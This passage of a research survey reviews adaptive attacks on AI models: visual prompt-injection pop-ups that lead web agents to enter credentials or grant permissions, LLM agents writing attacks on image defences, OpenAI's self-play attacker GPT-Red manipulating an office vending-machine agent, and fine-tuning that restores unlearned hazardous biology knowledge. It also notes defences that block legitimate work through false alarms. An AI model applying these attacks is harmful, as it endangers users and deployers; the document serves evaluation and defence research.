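The Attacker Moves Second attributes this to the input being text. Gradients are only a rough guide to token swaps, as with GCG, and even a slight rewording can change the model's behaviour unpredictably. GCG also needs a lot of computation. With its original settings, it runs for 500 steps and tests 512 candidates at each, a total of 256,000 queries for a 20-token suffix. A language model that writes whole sentences can change the framing of a request in a single attempt, which a series of one-token swaps is unlikely to do.

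The paper contains little direct evidence for this preference. Nasr and colleagues ran the gradient attack only on RPO, where it succeeded 96% of the time, compared with 98% for reinforcement learning. The case against gradients rests mostly on how slow and unreliable earlier gradient attacks had been. This preference is consistent with the ordering argument from the introduction, because a tester with the weights can also run a text search and use the token probabilities to score the candidates, as the reinforcement-learning attack did.

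### Ten rounds against web agents

Attackers of deployed agents rarely have unlimited attempts. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker ten rounds, counting the initial page. They tested two kinds of agent that carry out tasks on websites. A computer-use agent sees only screenshots, while a browser-use agent also gets a list of the buttons and fields on the page. The attacker controls a pop-up that looks harmless but leads somewhere malicious. An attack succeeds if the agent types into the attacker's sign-in page, grants a permission or requests a download before the defence intervenes.

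The benchmark combines ten websites, six pop-ups and three malicious outcomes, giving 180 pages for each kind of agent. The adaptive attacker knows how the defence works, including its prompts and decision rules, but has no access to weights or gradients. After each round, a language model rewrites the pop-up using feedback from the defence or the agent. Zhang and colleagues then test the chosen page in three new runs, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky success during the search.

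The adapted pages succeeded about 92% of the time on average for both kinds of agent. That average overstates the effect of adaptation, because the fixed pages had already succeeded about 90% of the time with no defence, and most of the defences barely changed that. Only the three defences below had substantially reduced the fixed pages' success rate.

| Defence | Agent | Fixed pages | Adapted pages |
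|---|---|---|---|
| SnapGuard | Browser-use | 15.9% | 80.6% |
| SnapGuard | Computer-use | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | Browser-use | 70.4% | 74.1% |
| DeAction | Computer-use | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD | Computer-use | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| Average of all 11 defences | Browser-use | 81.4% | 92.0% |
| Average of all 10 defences | Computer-use | 78.2% | 91.9% |

SnapGuard had looked by far the best, but nearly all its alarms came from a measure of how visually complex the screenshot was, so an attacker could remove most of the protection by changing the page's background. DeAction, which checks each action against the user's task, lost much less of its protection on browser-use agents. But it also raised false alarms in 43 of those agents' 60 runs on harmless pages, so part of its robustness came from blocking legitimate work.

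The adapted pages also worked as transfer attacks. Zhang and colleagues had fitted them to agents running on one small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and then tried the successful pages unchanged on two other models. Average success was between 84% and 95%, so an attacker who can't query the target could adapt the attack on another model. None of the three models is among the most capable, and the results may not hold for agents built on stronger ones.

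Zhang and colleagues also retrained one detector, WARD, on their attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attack fell from 87.0% to zero on browser-use agents and from 91.5% to zero on computer-use agents. But the detector raised false alarms on 76.7% and 38.9% of harmless pop-ups, respectively, up from 1.1%. It seems to have learned to flag pop-ups in general. Zhang and colleagues report no adaptive attack on the retrained detector, so the zeros apply only to the fixed attack, which is the problem the benchmark was meant to expose.

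### AutoAdvExBench: can a language model do the adapting?

If every defence needs its own attack, the shortage of people who can write attacks limits how many defences can be tested. AutoAdvExBench measures whether a language model can write attacks on image defences. The agent gets the defence's source code, a working way to run the model, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return altered versions of the images that stay within the budget. Anyone can check the result by running the images through the defended model, so the benchmark needs no judge.

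The benchmark has two parts. One contains 24 defences from a self-study course that Google published, with deliberately short and clear code. The other contains 51 implementations from real research projects. Carlini and colleagues started from more than 600,000 papers, narrowed these to 211 suitable defences with public code, and could get only 46 to run.

A defence counts as broken when robust accuracy falls below half of clean accuracy. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, the later conference version, give these success rates:

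| Attacker | Exercise-like defences | Real defences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Sonnet 3.5 and Opus 4 score nearly the same on the exercises, but Opus 4 breaks more than twice as many real defences, so a test with only the exercises would have missed most of the difference.

To show where the agents got stuck, the first version of the paper divides the work into four steps: run the model on an image, make the whole process differentiable, take one gradient step, and extend this to a full iterative attack. Of the 51 real defences, the best single agent at the time, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, completed the first step for 31, the second for 22, the third for 13 and the last for 11. It failed on the other 20 before starting the attack itself, often because the code altered the image in ways that were hard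 to rewrite. No agent broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, because the agents kept calling functions that didn't exist in it. When a defence masked its gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix them.

These were partly software engineering failures by models from early 2025. The conference figures are from July 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since, so the best agents of late 2026 could probably score well above 37%.

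The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some of the defences may be robust enough that no attacker could break them. An agent that found the best possible attack on every defence might therefore still score below 100%. For example, Mądry's adversarially trained network has 87.14% clean accuracy and keeps 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is just above half its clean accuracy (43.57%), so even AutoAttack would not count as breaking it. A break on this benchmark also doesn't always refute the original paper, because Carlini and colleagues may have used a simplified version of the defence or poor settings for it.

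In Claudini, a 2026 project, AI agents also developed new attacks on language models, and these attacks outperformed earlier automated ones.

### GPT-Red: an attacker trained by self-play

The agents in AutoAdvExBench were general-purpose models with suitable instructions. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that OpenAI trained specifically to attack. It works mainly on prompt injections.

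GPT-Red started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and learned through self-play, in which an attacker and several defending models train against each other. Each round of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The system picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, along with a defending model.
2. It chooses where the attack will go, usually in the result of a single tool call, and gives GPT-Red a goal, such as getting the defender to send out private data.
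3. GPT-Red drafts attacks, tries them on the defender and revises them, then submits one.
4. Automatic checks reject attacks that break the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
5. The defender carries on with its task. GPT-Red earns a reward if the attack works, and the defender earns one if it resists and completes the task.
6. Both models update their weights.

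As the defenders improve, old attacks stop earning rewards and GPT-Red has to find new ones. In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker relied on a narrow set of tricks. With many defenders, it learned to probe each one for particular weaknesses. In one experiment with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which is further evidence that fitting an attack to its target matters.

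Wallace and colleagues call this access black-box, but GPT-Red often receives more than text. Its queries can return the defender's token probabilities, the defender's full run and comments from judge models. An outsider attacking a finished product would usually see much less. In a test closer to that situation, GPT-Red attacked a vending machine run by an AI agent in OpenAI's office. It had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise on. It achieved all three of its goals on the real machine: cutting the price of an expensive item, having a new item ordered and sold far below cost, and cancelling another customer's order.

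### GPT-Red against people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human testers on scenarios from a 2025 prompt-injection contest, with GPT-5.1 as the target. GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%, according to OpenAI's summary of the work, *GPT‑Red* (2026).

The human figures in this comparison measure something different from those of Nasr and colleagues, whose finding seems to be the opposite. Their 100% counts a scenario as broken if anyone in a whole crowd succeeds. In OpenAI's comparison, Wallace and colleagues replaced the human-written attack in each environment with one written by GPT-Red, which could revise its attack as many times as its queries allowed. Those queries account for part of the gap. An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it could write only one attack without querying the target, and significantly better once it could query.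 Training then improved the results further. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of kinds of attack that it never considers.

### Who moved second?

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, then used GPT-Red to test it. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red's direct prompt injections, where the attack comes in the user's own message, now succeed 0.05% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol, one version of the model. Attacks planted in outside material, using scenarios from the same contest, succeed less than 4% of the time.

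These are large improvements, but the defender trained last. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained against GPT-Red, whose weights stayed fixed. GPT-Red can still revise its attacks as it queries GPT-5.6, so this is a harder test than a fixed list of attacks. A fuller test would train a new attacker against GPT-5.6 and measure how much its success rate rises.

GPT-5.6 did worse against less familiar attacks. Wallace and colleagues trained it on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and held back the stronger half, along with whole datasets and all of agentic coding. On these held-out tests, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks. Noise in the grading explains some of the failures, but a model that appears almost perfect against familiar attacks can evidently still fail quite often against others.

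As with sampled replies to jailbreaks, the success rate per attempt can understate a persistent attacker's chances. If each attempt independently had a 4% chance of breaking a scenario, 50 attempts on each scenario would break about 87% of them.

OpenAI also remarks that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, scoring so high that the tests no longer distinguish between them. GPT-5.6 resisted every human-written attack in the 2025 contest data, apart from one that the automatic grader marked wrongly. But those attacks were fixed and aimed at earlier models. Nasr and colleagues had warned that defences with near-perfect scores on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break. Saturation is therefore weak evidence that the models are safe, and it is a reason to replace the test.

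OpenAI's evaluation is better than most in one respect, because it included a check on whether GPT-5.6 had become robust by refusing legitimate requests or losing ability. OpenAI reports that it had done neither. The retrained web detector shows why this check is needed.

### An AI attacker as the universal tool

A supporter of universal tools could reply that, although the attacks have to change with the defence, the attacker could stay the same. A capable model can read how a defence works, query it, and write a new attack for it. A benchmark could then fix the attacking model, its instructions and its query budget, and let the model choose the attacks.

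Such a tool would answer much of the objection, especially since search without knowledge of the defence already succeeded in 76% of cases against MELON. It could also work with both white-box and black-box access, since the same agent could write gradient attacks when it has the weights and text attacks when it doesn't. It is less clear whether others could rely on its results.

Most outside testers may have more trouble finding a suitable model than paying for attacks. Training GPT-Red took about as much computation as OpenAI uses for the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent production model, which very few organisations could match. Running a general-purpose agent costs much less. In the first version of AutoAdvExBench, an attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, or roughly $38 to $281 for all 75. The reinforcement-learning attack of Nasr and colleagues used a closed model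 without safety training, which outsiders usually can't get, but their search attack used an ordinary commercial one.

Variance is harder to deal with, because an AI attacker may find a weakness in one run and miss it in the next. Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with GPT-5.5 on ten data-theft tasks, running each attacker three times. GPT-5.5 kept up with GPT-Red on the easy tasks but stalled on the hard ones. If an attacker has an even chance of solving each of ten tasks, independently, the number it solves in a run has a standard deviation of about 1.6, so one run could easily end with three successes and another with seven. Averaging three runs reduces the deviation to about 0.9. Ranking defences would need many more tasks or runs, and a tester who wants the worst case should combine the successes from all runs instead of averaging them.

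The attacker also changes over time. In AutoAdvExBench, Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences, while Opus 4 broke 30% of the same set. A score from an AI attacker therefore means little without the exact version of the model, and commercial providers retire old versions. Each time the benchmark adopted a stronger attacker, its maintainers would have to retest every defence.

Secrecy makes this worse, because other developers can't test their own models with GPT-Red. OpenAI keeps it for internal use so that attackers can't get the abilities it trained into the model, which is a reasonable precaution. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* puts the company's position more bluntly, as a belief that the model is too dangerous for anyone else to use. AutoAdvExBench, by contrast, has a public website, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example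 Defenses*, where readers can look up the logs of each attack by model and by defence.

When an AI attacker is kept secret, outsiders can check its successes more easily than its failures. Anyone who has the defended model and a copy of a successful attack can confirm that it works without running the attacker, but confirming that the attacker fails requires the attacker itself. Outsiders could check a success that OpenAI chose to share, such as the attack on the vending machine, but they can't check the 0.05% figure without GPT-Red.

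## Model tampering tests: what access to the weights reveals about weaker attackers

Nearly all the attacks described so far search for an input that makes the model fail. No tester can try every input, and future attackers will think of prompts that today's testers don't. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether a tester with access to the weights can partly make up for these missed inputs by attacking the model itself. In a tampering test, the tester changes either the weights, usually with a little extra training (fine-tuning), or the activations (the numbers passed between the model's layers), then checks whether behaviour that the developer had suppressed comes back.

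### Ceilings and rankings

Only experiments can show whether tampering results give an upper bound on what unknown prompts can achieve. The argument from the ordering of access levels doesn't settle this, because it compares two searches over the inputs of one model, whereas fine-tuning produces a different model. The original model may refuse a dangerous question under every possible prompt even if the fine-tuned model answers it, and a prompt may succeed where fine-tuning fails.

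Even a correct ceiling may not be useful. Suppose three models each comply with 5% of harmful requests under the best known prompt attack. A tester fine-tunes them, and a year later someone invents a better prompt attack.

| Model | Best known prompt attack | After fine-tuning | Prompt attack found a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5% | 12% | 10% |
| Q | 5% | 90% | 15% |
| R | 5% | 92% | 70% |

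None of the three models exceeded its ceiling. P's ceiling was valuable because it ruled out anything above 12% in advance. The ceilings for Q and R ruled out very little, and the two-point difference between them did not indicate that R would turn out much worse than Q. A milder form of tampering might have scored 20% on Q and 60% on R, which would have ranked them correctly but been too low as a ceiling for R.

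### Unlearned models under eleven attacks

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to try to remove Llama-3-8B-Instruct's knowledge of biology with possible harmful uses. They saved eight versions from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65. They also tested nine existing variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, all but one trained to refuse harmful requests.

The five input attacks included GCG, a version of PAIR and a handwritten prompt. The six tampering attacks were two kinds of change to internal activations, pruning (deleting the least important weights), brief training on harmless text, and two kinds of fine-tuning on more relevant material. For seven of the methods, the table gives the percentage of multiple-choice biology questions that the method's best version answered correctly. Guessing would score about 25%.

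| Unlearning method | No attack | Best input attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70 | 75 | 71 |
| Representation rerouting | 26 | 28 | 66 |
| RepNoise | 29 | 30 | 65 |
| PB&J | 31 | 32 | 64 |
| RMU | 26 | 34 | 57 |
| ELM | 24 | 38 | 71 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32 | 39 | 64 |
| TAR | 28 | 29 | 36 |

A tester who had only prompts would conclude that representation rerouting had removed almost all the knowledge. Fine-tuning brought most of it back. It is unlikely that the extra training simply taught the subject again, because a single update to the weights raised scores by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. TAR resisted tampering, but it had also lost much of its general ability, scoring 0.12 on a conversation test where the original model scored 0.78. (The eighth method, left out of the table, had the same problem and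 did not resist tampering.)

Every unlearned model in the table has a higher tampering score than input score, but the models rank differently on the two scores. Across the six methods that left the model usable, the correlation between the last two columns is only about 0.14. Six models are too few to prove much, but they resemble Q and R more than P.

### How well tampering predicted unseen prompts

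Che and colleagues used the input attacks as stand-ins for attacks not yet invented. On 64 of the 65 unlearned models, the better of the two main kinds of fine-tuning did at least as well as the best input attack. Fine-tuning also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, known only to the team members affiliated with the institute, on 60 of the 65 models. In the refusal experiments, fine-tuning gave a conservative estimate, meaning one at least as high as the prompts achieved, for every model except the one of the nine that its developer had trained to comply.

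Those figures are encouraging, but the 65 models all come from one base model, and most are successive versions from the same eight training runs, so they are not independent tests. The ceiling also became less reliable as the unseen attack became less familiar. Tampering no longer tended to be more successful than Cascade, a commercial attack that works over several turns of conversation, although the two attacks' results were still correlated.

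Milder tampering was better for ranking models. The success of pruning, training on harmless text and changing activations correlated with the success of prompt attacks. The correlations were weaker for the UK institute's attack, and only pruning and training on harmless text remained clearly related to it.

Input attacks predict one another well, so a tester who already has some prompt attacks may gain little from a correlation between tampering and input attacks. The success rates of input attacks had correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, while those for tampering were generally lower and more varied. To test whether tampering added anything, Che and colleagues predicted each model's worst result under any input attack from its results under a few other attacks, leaving out one unlearning method and one input attack at a time. With three attacks as predictors, allowing tampering attacks among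 them raised the share of variation explained from 0.77 to 0.82.

This is a modest gain, although Che and colleagues think it understates the benefit. Their two most effective input attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, had a correlation of 0.88, so leaving out one still left a similar attack in the data. A new attack might not resemble any of those already tested. But tampering did not consistently improve predictions of average success across input attacks, and results on one set of biology questions did little to predict results on a different biology evaluation from the UK institute. A tester therefore can't assume that a result for one kind of harm applies to another.

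Fine-tuning also took little compute. Several runs took 16 training steps or fewer, while GCG needed up to 25,600 forward passes. The main obstacle for an outside tester is getting access to the weights.

### When the test is too strong

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each pair of model and attack, it searched for the settings that made the model most harmful, but counted only results in which the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by 10% or less. This limit is necessary because tampering, unlike a prompt, can damage the model. Without the limit, one model still appeared highly harmful after its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%, though it may have been too impaired to give anyone much real help.

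On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best against it. The models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and no added defence all scored between 0.86 and 0.90. These scores are an important warning about open-weight models, but they barely distinguish one model from another.

A weaker attack, with less training and a much smaller share of harmful examples, produced larger differences. With tuned settings, a defence called Booster reduced harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07 on one model but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on another. Under the full-strength attack, every defended model in that comparison scored at least 0.82. Hossain and colleagues had tuned the defences against the weaker attack, so the lower scores may overstate how well the defences work. The researchers also didn't check whether the differences match how the models respond to new prompts.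 Instead of choosing one attack strength, a tester could repeat the test with increasing amounts of training and plot the results, much like a robustness curve.

Resistance to one strong attack does not guarantee resistance to simpler ones. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested models with safeguards against harmful fine-tuning. Two well-known attacks that need little compute and no gradient-based optimisation raised success rates from below 10% to between 16% and 96%. A low success rate under fine-tuning is good evidence of resistance to other attacks only if the tester has also tried several of them.

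### The case for giving auditors the weights

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that queries alone are too weak a basis for the audits that governments increasingly rely on. For example, an auditor without internal access can't test a filter separately from the model behind it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see code, training data and internal test results, which would help them decide where to look.

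They also argue that white-box attacks are better at finding harmful inputs. This is well supported for images, but for language models, Nasr and colleagues later preferred text search to gradients. The tampering results suggest that the main benefit of access to a language model's weights is the ability to change them.

Developers have reasons to refuse. Leaked weights or trade secrets could help competitors and criminals. An audit might also expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage the company's reputation and create legal liability. Hosting auditors on site costs money as well. Casper and colleagues consider the risk of leaks manageable, but expect developers to keep limiting access unless the law requires more. They propose three kinds of safeguard:

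- Remote access through an interface that lets auditors run white-box procedures on the developer's computers without copying the weights. Auditors could first develop their tests on a mock model.
- Supervised work in a secure room at the developer's offices, similar to the way international inspectors visit nuclear facilities.
- Confidentiality contracts and rules against conflicts of interest, as in financial auditing.

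Remote access suits tampering tests because the auditor could submit a training job and receive only the scores. It is harder to make safe for other tests, since some internal values would let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Someone would therefore have to rule on disputed requests for internal values.

Black-box tests have the advantage of showing how a system behaves in practice, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out, whereas a tampered model is one the developer never deployed. The paper treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and asks when an auditor needs more.

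### What outside testers get in 2026

*Frontier AI Auditing* reports that developers still decide what access outside testers get. It gives a US government centre, the UK AI Security Institute and two non-profits, METR and Apollo Research, as examples of testers that have had access to more than an interface.

Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the work on the Safety and Security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The European Commission describes the chapter as relevant only to the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Companies can instead show compliance with the law in another way, but those that sign must undergo independent external evaluation, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a company is exempt if its model is "similarly safe"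 to one that already complies or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

The code requires "appropriate" access, which doesn't by itself guarantee access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues suggest white-box access for models with a sudden jump in capabilities, or when a release decision depends on the evaluation. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, including by requesting access to models.

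The United States relies on voluntary access. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, invites developers to give the government access to "covered frontier models". The official text in the Federal Register sets conditions on confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models qualify. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump Signs Order Inviting Voluntary Review of Frontier AI Models* reports that access can last up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners, and that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

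Some companies had voluntarily submitted models to the government's testing centre before the order. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI covered access before and after release but did not provide for public transparency about the tests.

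Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finalised the new framework, which includes tests of models' hacking abilities, in August. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the government had not published it, so outsiders can't tell whether "access" in the framework means an interface or the weights. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the classified threshold and decides which models meet it, and recommends independent assessors from federally funded research centres. The testing centre's independence is also a concern because, as PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November, officials there had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

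### Open-weight and served models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, so a tampering test measures an attack that people can carry out. Yet Che and colleagues note that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering. Once the weights are public, the developer can't supervise later training or repair the copies, so any protection has to be built into the model before release. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) finds that removing dangerous material from the training data is a useful but not unbreakable safeguard for such models.

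When a company keeps the weights and serves the model through an interface, a high tampering score shows that the model still has the dangerous ability and that a better prompt might elicit it. The score doesn't show that such a prompt exists or would get past the company's filters. The risk rises toward that of an open-weight model if someone steals the weights. It also rises if the company lets customers fine-tune the model, although the company can inspect their training data.

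A low tampering score would be more informative for a served model. *Powering up AI Capability Evaluations with Model Tampering Attacks* (Casper, 2025) argues that resistance to fine-tuning could form the basis of a safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptable. If a tester with the weights can't recover a dangerous ability, a user with only prompts probably can't either. Few current models would support such a case. Of the eight unlearning methods that Che and colleagues tested, only TAR came close, and the model it produced could barely hold a conversation.
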